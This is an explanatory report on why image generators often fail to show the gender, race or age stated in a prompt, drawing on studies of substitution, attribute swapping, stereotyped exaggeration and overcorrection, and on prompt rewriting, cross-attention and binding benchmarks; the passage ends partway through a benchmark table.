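# When naming gender, race or age in a prompt backfires in generative models

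## How a prompt becomes an image, and what counts as a backfire

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone produce 4 billion images a week. A user who wants a picture of a person may name a gender, race or age in the prompt. Sometimes this backfires, and the picture shows someone other than the person described, a caricature, or a person changed by a diversity rule that the user never saw. Language models, which write text, and image editors, which alter existing photographs, have related problems.

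If a model is given the prompt "a female surgeon and a male nurse" three times, it could fail in three different ways. The first image shows two men. This is substitution, because the model drew a man in place of the woman. The second image shows a man and a woman, but the woman is handing the man a scalpel. Both genders appear but on the wrong people, which is called swapping, and a check that only counted men and women would miss it. In the third image the genders match the jobs, but the surgeon has glossy lips and a tight coat and poses as if for an advertisement. This is exaggeration, where the requested attribute appears along with stereotyped features that nobody asked for.

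The fourth failure is overcorrection, a push for diversity that alters something the request had already fixed. Suppose the user extended the prompt to "a Korean female surgeon and a male nurse", software between the user and the model added a hidden line asking for varied ethnicities, and the surgeon came out South Asian. With the original prompt, which leaves race out, the same line might annoy the user, but the picture would not contradict the request. Overcorrection also includes replacing one skew with another, as when a generator that drew nearly every surgeon as a man begins to draw nearly every surgeon as a woman.

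So the verdict depends on what the prompt settled. An attribute is stated if the prompt names it, like the surgeon's gender here. It is implied if the subject fixes it without naming it. For example, "a medieval pope" mentions neither gender nor race but leaves little doubt about either. Every other attribute is open, including the race of both people in the original prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety document for an earlier image generator, similarly distinguished "grounded" prompts, which specify the scene well, from "ungrounded" ones, which the software would then fill in. Implied attributes fit poorly into these two categories. A program that looks for words about race finds none in a request for German soldiers of the Second World War. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* recounts that Google's Gemini drew such soldiers as racially diverse in early 2024.

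### From the user's words to the finished picture

A commercial image generator is a chain of programs, but some problems start with the prompt itself. For example, "a Black surgeon and nurse" may describe one Black person or two.

In an optional step called prompt rewriting, software, usually a language model, changes the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Vendors do this mainly because a longer description tends to give a better picture. In an example from Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a manual for the company's Imagen generator, an 18-word prompt about a raccoon in a top hat grows to more than 120 words, adding a tuxedo, a bow tie and a dramatic shadow. Those additions are harmless, but similar embellishment of a prompt for a female surgeon could add the glossy lips.

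Prompt rewriting has also been used to add diversity. Microsoft, which sold access to DALL·E 3 until it retired the model in March 2026, wrote in *Prompt transformation* that the step aimed at "more diverse and higher-quality images", and customers could not switch it off. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that automatic rewriting might alter the meaning of a prompt. In *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained about a farm scene for which the rewritten prompt specified a Hispanic boy with a South Asian mother, a Black father and a white younger brother. The user admitted that the original prompt had not specified anyone's race, so the software had added details without overriding any the user had given. Added words can fail in the same ways as words the user typed, and this user thought the picture did a poor job of showing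 all that variety.

OpenAI still has a language model rewrite prompts before generating images. Its current developer guide, *Image generation*, says that when the model calls the image tool, it automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance". The guide's example is a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt gives it to the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. If the detail were a person's gender instead of a scarf, this kind of rewriting could cause swapping, or substitution if it dropped a word. Newer products do more at this step. The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can reason about the request and search the web before generating an image.

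A user can sometimes find out whether the rewriter caused the error. OpenAI returns the revised text to developers in a field called `revised_prompt`. If that text still contains "a female surgeon" and the picture shows a man, the error arose after the rewriting step. Google's Imagen allows the same check only for prompts of fewer than 30 words, but a detailed description of a person will soon reach that length.

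The text encoder then converts the words into lists of numbers that the image model can use. These numbers have to preserve which adjective belongs to which noun, a task researchers call attribute binding. If they encode "female", "male", "surgeon" and "nurse" but only weakly encode which gender goes with which job, the model is likely to swap the genders.

The image model in DALL·E 3, like most of the openly available generators that researchers test, is a diffusion model. It begins with random noise and removes it in steps, while the encoded prompt steers each step towards a picture that fits the words. The result depends as much on what the model learned from its training pictures as on the prompt. If surgeons in those pictures were mostly men, that association can override the word "female" and cause substitution. If the pictures with women in them were disproportionately glamorous, exaggeration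 follows even when the model draws a woman as asked. Developers' choices about training data also affect the result. OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent training images when it built DALL·E 3, partly because the filtered sexual material contained a disproportionate number of images of women, and removing it had made the model less likely to draw women. Training choices meant to increase diversity can also overcorrect, even with no hidden text in the prompt.

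A demographic word describing one person can also affect how the model depicts someone nearby. OpenAI tested a prompt for a concert with a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar. The prompt specified the man's race but not the woman's. When he was "Asian", she tended to appear Asian too, but when he was "African", she did not change to match. In this report, "spillover" means a change in features that the demographic word was not meant to describe.

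The output filter comes last. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model screens the request, then a second model checks everything that enters the image generator and the picture that leaves it. All these checks look for policy violations, such as sexual or violent content. None is described as comparing the surgeon's gender with the prompt, so a picture of the wrong person passes. This kind of filter can withhold a picture, but that is a refusal, which is a different problem from showing the wrong person. DALL·E 3 was an exception, because when its classifier flagged a sexualised picture, the system ran the prompt again and steered the new attempt away from such images. A filter that does this can change how a woman looks, presumably for the better in most cases.

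### Why a skewed default is a different problem

Much of the research cited on this subject used prompts that named no group. Such studies measure the default, meaning what a model tends to produce when the prompt leaves gender, race or age open. In a clear example, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. He used four prompts, "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic", and generated 400 pictures per prompt from each model, 3,200 in all. Software then labelled the faces.

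Overall, 96.4% of the pictures were labelled white (95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT). No one in Gemini's 1,600 pictures was labelled Black or Asian. Women made up 93.7% of Gemini's results but 29.4% of GPT's, and the choice of noun made a large difference for one of the models.

| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
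| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |

These numbers are lopsided, but none of the 3,200 pictures contradicted its prompt, since a white man is a correct answer to "a human being". The fault appears only across the collection, so a user who makes a single picture cannot see it. Someone who dislikes the default can name the person they want, whereas in a backfire the user has already done that and it did not work. The study cannot show how often either model would draw a Black woman on request, because Balestri never requested one, an omission he lists among the study's limitations. Answering that question would require measuring compliance, the share of outputs that show what the prompt stated, which could be excellent even in a model with a terrible default.

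The two problems are related, because a stated attribute has to overcome the model's default, and overcorrection comes from efforts to fix that default. Balestri suggests that Gemini's surplus of women may result from training meant to offset an older male bias. This is a guess, since he could observe only the outputs, and his own race figures don't fit it well. A developer's strong push for diversity would have had to shift gender almost entirely to one side while barely changing race. OpenAI has also released three newer versions of its image generator since he collected his pictures, so the percentages apply to the products as they were in January.

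### How researchers label a person who does not exist

A generated person has no identity to check, so every percentage of this kind measures perceived gender, race or age, meaning the label that a human or a program gives to a face.

Human annotators can label the images, but they are slow and their disagreements follow patterns. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to sort faces by race. The raters classified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time, but they often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. For the main analysis, the team merged those three groups into one category, "Others". Researchers who use that category cannot detect when a model draws an Indian woman in response to a prompt for a Mexican one.

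Most large studies use face classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled photographs. The best known is FairFace, whose photographs are each labelled with one of seven races and one of two genders, as *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) explains. Wei and colleagues report that, on photographs of real people, FairFace is right about gender 97% of the time, race 90% and age group 73%, with most of the age errors falling into the neighbouring group. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that accuracy varied among three tools tested on 1,832 generated faces with known labels. FairFace and CLIP, a general model that matches images to text, scored 95% to 96% on race and above 99% on gender, while DeepFace scored 88% on race and 93% on gender.

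An earlier test gives another reason for caution about DeepFace, the tool Balestri used. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) found that it leaned towards labelling generated faces white in four of six occupations. Errors of that size could not produce a gap as wide as the one between Gemini and GPT on gender. The race result is solid for GPT as well, because Balestri also measured skin colour directly. Depending on the prompt, 89% to 94% of the people GPT generated fell into the two palest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification of skin. For Gemini, about 71% of the people generated with the prompt "a person" fell into the third and fourth types, though DeepFace labelled nearly all of Gemini's people white. Skin tone is not race, and Balestri points out that painted-on blush darkens the measurement, but "96% white" is still better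 supported for GPT than for Gemini.

The third method is to show the picture to a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers questions about them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, for which they generated over three million pictures from 3,217 prompts that named no gender. Their software isolated each person from the rest of the picture and asked the model whether that person was female, male or unclear. This kept the background, such as a workshop or a nursery, from influencing the answer. The answers almost always matched human labels.

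This pipeline would not work for the surgeon and the nurse, because the team discarded every picture that contained both a man and a woman. Balestri's software labelled only the largest face. Both choices are sensible for measuring a default, but they prevent anyone from detecting a swap. That requires establishing which of the two people is the surgeon, and a tightly cropped face does not show it.

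A gender classifier can also miss exaggeration. If a prompt for a female surgeon produces a woman who looks like she belongs in a perfume advertisement, the classifier labels her "female" and the image counts as a success. Stereotyped features may even make that label more likely. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* used software to describe faces in words, then removed "man" and "woman" from the descriptions. Mentions of beards and red lipstick remained and still influenced the gender label.

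The way researchers test the labelling tools is also circular. To check FairFace on synthetic faces, Wei and colleagues generated portraits from prompts that stated the attributes, such as "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female", and treated the prompt as the right answer. If the generator had drawn a man, FairFace would have been marked wrong for correctly reporting one. A poor score on such a test could therefore mean a bad classifier or a generator that did not follow the prompt, and the score cannot show which. A good score is more informative, because it normally requires both to work. FairFace's gender labels matched the prompts almost perfectly, so it is fair to conclude that the eight generators almost always drew the gender named when the prompt asked for a portrait of one man or one woman.

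## When the model does not draw the person requested

A plain portrait of one man or one woman is an easy request because nothing else in the prompt conflicts with the stated gender. Many prompts also name a job, a place or a condition that the model associates with a different kind of person, and the image may then not show the stated attribute. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, tested such conflicts on three generators: Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run; DALL·E 3, used through ChatGPT; and Adobe's Firefly. They ran a short prompt such as "Korean soldier" to find the default, then added a word that went against it, either early in the prompt ("a female Korean soldier") or at the end ("a Korean soldier who is female").

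The two phrasings mean the same thing, but they gave opposite results in Stable Diffusion. The first produced 42 women in 50 images, and the other eight cut the soldier off. The second produced 48 men and no women. The table gives the number of images that clearly showed the stated attribute for this pair of prompts and three others.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion | DALL·E 3 | Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|
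| a female Korean soldier | 42 of 50 | 37 of 59 | 52 of 52 |
| a Korean soldier who is female | 0 of 50 | 61 of 89 | 52 of 52 |
| a woman American football player | 36 of 50 | 26 of 26 | 52 of 52 |
| an American football player who is a woman | 5 of 50 | 21 of 21 | 41 of 52 |
| woman monk | 49 of 50 | 23 of 25 | 52 of 52 |
| monk who is a woman | 50 of 50 | 22 of 23 | 32 of 52 |
| Black monk | 50 of 50 | 17 of 33 | 34 of 52 |
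| monk who is black | 0 of 50 | 3 of 53 | 26 of 52 |

Not all of the remaining images show the wrong person. DALL·E 3, for example, never drew a male soldier for either wording, but it often cut the figure off. Its results are the least reliable of the three because ChatGPT limited the number of requests, so the researchers asked for grids of small pictures, and because ChatGPT expanded their prompts, sometimes shifting the focus to the background. Still, DALL·E 3 clearly substituted one race for another when asked for a "monk who is black", since 35 of the 53 people it drew were Asian.

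Across 16 base prompts, all three generators matched the request more closely when the added word came first. Shin and colleagues scored the distance between the pictures and the request from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Stable Diffusion averaged 0.26 with the word first and 0.65 with it last. The corresponding averages were 0.36 and 0.56 for Firefly, and 0.41 and 0.51 for DALL·E 3.

They suggest that a word at the start of the prompt gets more emphasis. The text encoder may also play a part. In the versions of Stable Diffusion common at the time, it processed a prompt from left to right, so the numbers representing "soldier" could reflect the word "female" only if "female" came first. Word order can't be the whole explanation, because "monk who is a woman" worked every time and "a pastor who is a woman" worked 46 times out of 50, while the same phrasing for a football player worked five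 times. Without the added words, Stable Diffusion drew men almost every time for all three (50, 49 and 50 out of 50). So how often the model draws men by default does not, on its own, predict how hard it will be to get a woman instead. Presumably the training pictures included plenty of nuns and some female pastors, but very few female football players.

A model whose default pictures are balanced can also fail to follow the prompt. Firefly drew 28 men and 24 women for "monk", but it still drew 20 men for "monk who is a woman". It drew a Black couple all 52 times for "a black lesbian couple", but only eight times for "a lesbian couple who is black". Firefly may have been steering its pictures towards variety and following the user's choice only when it came first. Shin and colleagues did not test this, but they complain that such balancing is opaque, which makes its effect on a prompt hard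 to understand.

All of these counts date from early 2024 or earlier, and the authors judged every image themselves. The counts are good evidence that a stated attribute can fail completely and that rewording the prompt can fix it, but poor evidence of how often today's products fail.

### Poverty, wealth and race

In some older failures with race, the model adds features of the requested race but keeps much of the stereotype it would otherwise draw. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion drew dark-skinned faces for "a poor person", a prompt that names no race. When the researchers asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, and the word "white" mostly added details such as blue eyes. Likewise, many of the images for "a white terrorist"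 had the long beards that the paper links to stereotypes of Middle Eastern men.

These partial substitutions are hard to count. If a classifier has to assign one race to a dark-skinned face with blue eyes, the image might count as a success or a failure depending on which feature the classifier weights more heavily.

In other prompts, the same conflict led the model to draw the stated group correctly but get the rest of the request wrong. When the researchers asked for "a photo of an African man and his fancy house", Stable Diffusion drew an African man with a simple hut or a broken structure. Changing "fancy house" to "mansion" did not help. For "a photo of a wealthy African man and his house", the man wore a suit but the house stayed the same. The model associated "African" with poverty strongly enough to override an explicit word for wealth. A Google image search for "African man and his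 mansion" turned up a richly dressed African man in front of an ornate house, so a lack of suitable photographs on the web does not explain the failure.

OpenAI's DALL·E had extra safeguards by then, and it drew people with a range of skin tones when a prompt named only an occupation. The safeguards did not prevent less obvious stereotyping. Houses next to "an African man" still looked simpler and more worn than houses next to "an American man". When the prompt was "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled person appeared to be listening to somebody else. Replacing "disabled" with "blonde" produced a picture of the woman leading the meeting.

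Bianchi and colleagues deliberately chose striking examples and gave no success rates for these prompts. The examples show that the failures occurred in 2022, but not how often a user would have encountered them.

### Black doctors and white children

In the best-known case, Arsenii Alenichev, Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens tried to reverse the "white saviour" picture, in which a white doctor or aid worker rescues African children. They used version 5.1 of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and described the attempt in *The Lancet Global Health* in August 2023. One of their prompts, quoted by Oxford's Ethox Centre, was "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism". The resulting picture showed a white doctor helping Black children.

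Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) reports that requests for Black doctors with white children produced more than 350 images, none of which showed what the team wanted. Almost all the children were Black, and by Alenichev's estimate the doctors were white in 22 images, or about 6%. The team also asked for traditional African healers helping white children. Of the 152 results, 25 showed white men in beads and boldly printed clothes, and only one showed a Black healer with a white child. That child was shirtless and wore several beaded necklaces. *Perpetuating Prejudice*, from Peeters Grietens's employer, the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, puts the attempts at "over 300" and says that the patients had dark skin every time.

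The same project also found that 148 of 150 pictures of HIV patients receiving care showed Black patients. This figure is often cited with the ones above, but it measures a default rather than a failure to follow the prompt. The example prompt, "HIV patient receiving care", named no race.

The most informative result is not quantified. Midjourney did fine when asked for Black African doctors alone or for white suffering children alone, so it could draw each group, and the words for suffering were not enough on their own to make it draw the children as Black. It failed when a prompt combined the two groups. In most of those images it drew the doctor as requested but not the children, which is substitution. Images that reversed both races may be cases of swapping, which needs a different kind of test.

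Alenichev acknowledged that this was not a rigorous study. The team kept changing the wording to find one that worked, so the 350 images are not repeated trials of one prompt, and a different set of wordings would have given a different count. Still, none of the attempts succeeded, so the result needs little statistical analysis.

Other generators have failed in the same way as Midjourney. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* describes a small test of several generators, including Firefly, with 16 pictures from each. None of them drew a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child. The test is weaker evidence about stated attributes, because the prompt described doctors from Ghana and children in a hospital in Oslo without stating their race.

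It is less clear whether the original request works now. Sadki (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, reports on a February 2026 panel where Alenichev presented Midjourney experiments with nearly the same prompt. Midjourney refused at first. A complex prompt eventually produced the scene, but as he kept iterating, the pictures began to "drift towards whiteness", until the doctor was white and the children were Black. If the experiments are recent, they show some progress, because the 2023 team never got a Black doctor and a white child from the doctor prompts. But Sadki gives no counts, model version or test date, so the experiments may not be recent.

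The drift is a practical problem because a user who gets the right person on the first attempt and then asks for a different background may also get a different person.

The newspaper Milwaukee Independent had a similar experience when it tried to make pictures of Ezekiel Gillespie, a Black man who won a voting-rights case in Wisconsin in 1866. None of its 48 attempts correctly showed him as Black, even though the prompts specified it. Some of the faces were ambiguous and others were plainly white. This is one newsroom's account of one project, but the direction of the error is interesting because the default here was white.

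Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, also could not get Midjourney to draw stylish older Africans on a fashion runway using words alone. He told the US radio network NPR, whose story Michigan Public republished, that prompts such as "elegant African man on the runway" produced people who looked tattered and poor. He got the pictures he wanted after giving Midjourney around 40 images to imitate, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows, some of which he had altered in Photoshop. The model could evidently draw such people when it had images to imitate.

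### Why the other words can win

The usual explanation is the training pictures. Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) argue in *The elephant in the room* that decades of charity appeals, tourist advertising and films about Africa gave image generators a stock of suffering children, white helpers and wildlife to recombine. In their example, Midjourney drew an elephant as the doctor for the prompt "doctors help children in Africa". They acknowledge that the link is an inference because the training data is secret, and they doubt that cleaning up datasets would be more than a short-term fix. The explanation accounts for what the model draws by default, but not for why it still draws this when users explicitly ask for something else.

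A model may not draw the person requested partly because the other words in the prompt are not neutral. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, measured this for gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated 1,000 images of "a photo of a female" and 1,000 of "a photo of a male", then averaged the numerical representations of each set to get a female and a male reference point. Using prompts that stated no gender, they then measured how close individual words were to each reference point.

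In "an assistant wearing a pink hat", the word "pink" lay close to the female point. "Hat" lay closer to the male one, but the model already tended to draw assistants as women, and the authors think the pink hat as a whole strengthened that tendency. "Orange" leaned male. Adding "wearing a scarf" raised the gender skew for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, on a scale where 0 is an even split, while "carrying a briefcase" reduced the skew for secretaries. By extension, a prompt for a male assistant in a pink hat combines "male" with other words that lean female.

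An obvious remedy is to take the gender out of the other words. If *c* is the list of numbers for a word and *s* is the list for "woman", the adjusted word is

c* = c − (⟨c, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩) s

where ⟨c, s⟩ measures how far the two lists point in the same direction. Whatever *c* had in common with "woman" is gone from *c*\*. When Li and colleagues did this to the phrase "an assistant", or to the phrase "a pink hat", the person in the picture came out looking male. Doing it to "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone changed little, apparently because neighbouring words carry some of one another's meaning. And when they did it to both phrases at once, the picture contained a hat and no person. What "woman" has in common with "assistant" is partly gender and partly the fact that both are human beings, and the subtraction removed both.

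Forcing a gender can spoil a picture. To measure this effect, the researchers generated 200 images per occupation from prompts that also specified clothes, objects and colours, and compared several methods that push the model towards equal numbers of men and women. They used three scores. Fairness discrepancy is 0 for an even gender split and approaches 1 when nearly everyone is the same gender. Text match, from 0 to 1, comes from a vision-language model that rates how well the picture fits the prompt. The combined score is the harmonic mean of text match and one minus the discrepancy, so it is high only when the pictures fit their prompts and the gender split is close to even.

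| Method | Fairness discrepancy (lower is better) | Text match (higher is better) | Combined score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unaltered | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| SelfDisc | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| FairQueue | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

SelfDisc, which edits the model's internal representation of a concept, barely helped. FairQueue, which works on the prompt, almost eliminated the skew, but in many of its pictures the person's profession was no longer recognisable. The study's own method removes the gendered part of the surrounding words, then adds a measured amount of the other gender while the picture is forming. It reached the same balance while matching the text almost as well as before, so the damage seems to come from crude forcing and to be avoidable. However, the method aims for an even split over 200 pictures,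 and the study does not test whether the model draws a male assistant when asked for one. The model it used, Stable Diffusion 1.5, also dates from 2022.

### Income, scenery and the pull of the job title

Newer commercial models have similar associations, including with words about money. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) asked three of them (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image-mini and xAI's Grok 2) for identity-card portraits of people in 210 occupations. Each prompt described the person as from a "high" or "low" income family, and none stated a race or skin colour. A language model then rated the 2,515 usable faces on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest skin) to 10 (darkest).

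Low-income portraits were darker in all three models. The average rose from 2.9 for high-income portraits to 4.4 for low-income ones with Gemini, from 3.5 to 5.1 with GPT-5 Image-mini, and from 4.3 to 5.1 with Grok. In the high-income portraits, 96% of faces fell in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69% in the low-income ones. A stricter prompt that also specified a neutral expression, no makeup and a plain background narrowed the gap slightly, but the reduction was within the margin of error.

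The rater, GPT-5 mini, was off by almost one step on average when the team tested it on photographs of real people. Random errors of that size would mostly cancel out over hundreds of portraits, and both income groups went through the same process, so the gap between them is probably real. The gap makes Bianchi's "white poor person" easier to understand, because words about poverty still lead models from 2025 to draw darker skin. These prompts did not test whether such words would still override "white."

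Even near-synonyms can change who appears. In *What Does a Doctor Look Like?*, Heer-Stavert compared 24 ChatGPT pictures of doctors, eight each for the NHS (Britain's public health service), the UK and the US. The "NHS" doctors were mostly from ethnic minorities and the "UK" doctors were white, although most doctors in the UK work for the NHS. According to BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics*, he suggested that the "NHS" prompt may reflect what is distinctive about that workforce rather than its actual proportions. Eight pictures per wording can only illustrate the problem, but a user who adds "NHS" to a prompt probably doesn't expect it to affect the doctor's ethnicity.

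*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unrelated setting would weaken any gender association a job title carries. It covered 92 occupations and four publicly downloadable models: FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. The main prompts stated no gender, race or age. Each occupation appeared with no setting, in a setting that suited the job and in one unrelated to it, for a total of 66,240 images.

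The setting made almost no difference to gender. Depending on the model, women appeared in 98% to 100% of the images of dancers and 99% of those of nurses, while men appeared in 94% to 100% of those of mechanics. For most of these jobs, the share changed by no more than five percentage points between kinds of setting. The largest change was eight points, for mechanics in FLUX.1. Some equipment, such as welders' gloves and bakers' aprons, also appeared at about the same rate wherever the prompt placed the worker.

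The paper also reports that features became more concentrated in settings unrelated to the person's job. The different jobs looked more like one another in these settings, but no particular job became more stereotyped, as the paper acknowledges. Its concentration score is 0 when all the possible labels are equally common and 1 when a single label accounts for everything. The score rose from 0.452 to 0.499 with all occupations pooled, but fell from 0.724 to 0.694 when calculated for each occupation and then averaged. The unrelated settings did little to weaken each job's association with one gender.

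Kolli and colleagues ran some prompts that stated an attribute, such as "a photo of a male bartender", to check their labelling software. Across 2,200 images per model, the software found the stated attribute in 86.4% of the pictures from FLUX.1, 90.3% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 92.0% from Qwen-Image and 92.1% from Stable Diffusion XL. These figures are not reliable compliance rates, because the team picked attributes that already dominated the pictures of each role, so the prompts mostly asked for what the models would have drawn anyway. Some of the misses may also be labelling errors. A female carpenter would be a much harder request, since the same four models drew carpenters as men 97% to 100% of the time when the prompt did not specify gender.

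## When gender or race goes to the wrong person in the picture

A prompt for a female carpenter has to overcome the model's association of carpentry with men. If a prompt describes two people, the model also has to match each description to the right person.

If a model given the prompt "a female doctor and a male nurse" swaps the genders, its picture fits the usual associations of both jobs better than the one the user wanted. The model would probably get the reverse prompt, "a male doctor and a female nurse", right even if it ignored the grammar, so success with that prompt is weak evidence of attribute binding.

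### How the pairings get lost

The error can start in the text encoder, which adjusts the numbers representing each word to reflect the words around it. For the genders to go to the right people in "a female doctor and a male nurse", the numbers for "doctor" need to reflect "female", and those for "nurse" need to reflect "male" more strongly than "female". If the encoder reads from left to right, only "female" can affect the numbers for "doctor", but both gender words can affect those for "nurse" because it comes after them.

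Some generators also use a summary of the whole prompt. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* explains that FLUX.1 receives the prompt in two forms. One encoder supplies it word by word, and another supplies a single list of 768 numbers that influences the entire picture. A summary like this can easily record that the prompt mentions a woman, a man, a doctor and a nurse, but it is poorly suited to recording which person is the doctor and which is the nurse.

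In another experiment from the same study, the researchers compared the encoded forms of prompts such as "a photo of a nurse" with and without a demographic word, and averaged the differences to get a numerical "direction" for each group. When they added one of these directions to the summary for prompts that described two to four people without naming a group, everyone in the picture tended to shift towards the same group. They scored variety within a picture from 0, when everyone has the same perceived race and gender, to 1, when the mix is as varied as possible. In FLUX.1, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.29 with this change to the summary. It rose to 0.79 when they instead applied a different direction to the area around each person.

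The next step is cross-attention, the mechanism through which the image model consults the encoded words. The model divides the unfinished picture into small patches and calculates how much each patch should draw on each word. If *q* is the list of numbers for a patch and *k*ᵥ is the list for a word *v*, the weight of a particular word *w* in that patch is

weight(*w*) = exp(*q*·*k*𝓌 / √*d*) / Σᵥ exp(*q*·*k*ᵥ / √*d*)

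where *d* is the length of the lists and the sum covers every word in the prompt. The weights add up to 1, so each patch receives a mixture of all the words. Nothing in the formula refers to grammar. "Male" gets a high weight in the nurse's face only if the numbers for that patch and that word happen to match well.

Suppose the patches that will become the nurse's face give "male" a weight of 0.20 and "female" a weight of 0.17, so the stated gender has only a small advantage. The same patches also draw heavily on "nurse", and if most nurses in the training pictures were women, that word makes a female face more likely. This effect can easily outweigh the small advantage of "male". The reverse happens with the doctor's face, so the two genders are swapped.

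Newer models, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, process words and image patches together, and the patches can also draw on one another. Features can therefore pass from one person to the other without going through a word. The models do separate people to some extent. The steering study trained a small program to find each person's outline in FLUX.1's attention patterns, and it worked best about four steps into a 21-step process. So each person's position is available early, even when the features described in the prompt end up on the wrong person.

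### Evidence from fruit and furniture

The most detailed recent evidence on this mechanism comes from objects, not people. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion 2 to choose which of several captions best fit an existing picture. They added noise to the picture and measured how well the model predicted that noise under each caption. The caption with the smallest error counted as the model's answer.

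Their test measures concept association bias, a term from earlier work by Tang and colleagues for the tendency to treat a description as an unordered set of concepts and pair them by learned association. Given a picture of a strawberry and a banana, a biased model may match the picture to "a yellow strawberry" rather than "a red strawberry", because the word "strawberry" already accounts for the red but not for the banana's yellow.

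If *B* is the share of answers that give the object its own attribute and *M* is the share that give it the other object's attribute, the bias is

CAB = (*M* − *B* + 1) / 2

A score of 1 means the model always picks the other object's attribute, and 0 means it always picks the right one. The last column of the table gives the score for OpenCLIP, a model that matches whole images to whole captions and has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2.

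| Attribute | Right object's attribute, *B* | Other object's attribute, *M* | CAB | CAB for OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colours | 21.2% | 64.0% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Unnatural colours | 61.5% | 33.9% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Parts | 11.2% | 16.0% | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Material or texture | 7.9% | 15.6% | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Shape | 55.4% | 44.6% | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Size | 53.3% | 46.7% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Temperature | 48.7% | 51.3% | 0.51 | 0.74 |

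With natural colours, Stable Diffusion chose the wrong object's colour three times as often as the right one. In the last three rows, the two shares add up to 100%, and the model did about as well as chance.

Middle scores are ambiguous, because a model that gets almost everything wrong can also score close to 0.5. For materials, Stable Diffusion gave neither object the right attribute in more than three quarters of cases. Fathi and colleagues write that it bound attributes correctly more often than OpenCLIP in all five categories other than colour, but their own figures for materials show the opposite, with 7.9% for Stable Diffusion and 25.9% for OpenCLIP. Stable Diffusion still did better in most categories. Both models use the same encoder, so the encoder can't be the only cause of the difference, and the way a model matches words to the picture must matter too.

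The effect of habit is clearest in the two colour rows. For the second row, the researchers used DALL·E 3 to make pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as orange strawberries and purple bananas. Without the typical colours, the right answer became more common than the wrong one. Some of that improvement may come from easier pictures, since the model recognised the colour of a single object 100% of the time in this set and only 78% in the natural one.

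Fathi and colleagues also mapped where the word "carrot" acted in a picture of a carrot and an eggplant. It acted on the carrot when the caption was "an orange carrot", but on the eggplant when the caption was "a purple carrot". In another test, they used the model to redraw a picture of a table and a round clock. When the caption described a square table, squared shapes appeared on the clock while the table hardly changed. When they removed the word "square", the clock stayed as it was.

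These results apply only partly to people. A classifier works from a finished picture, whereas a generator has to produce an unusual combination from the words alone. Earlier work cited in the study found that diffusion models do this badly. A female doctor is also far less unusual than a purple banana. Still, a model that can misapply "square" to a clock could plausibly misapply "female" to a nurse.

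### How well current models bind

GenEval, a standard test of image generators, includes prompts that ask for two objects, each with its own colour. The table combines scores from *Mamoda2.5* (2026) and *Nucleus-Image* (2026), two papers that each introduce a new image generator.

| Model | One coloured object | Two objects, no colours | Two objects, each with its own colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 74% | 81% | 47% |
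| Qwen-Image | 88% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT Image 1 (high quality) | 92% | 92% | 61% |
| Nucleus-Image | 92% | 95% | 71% |

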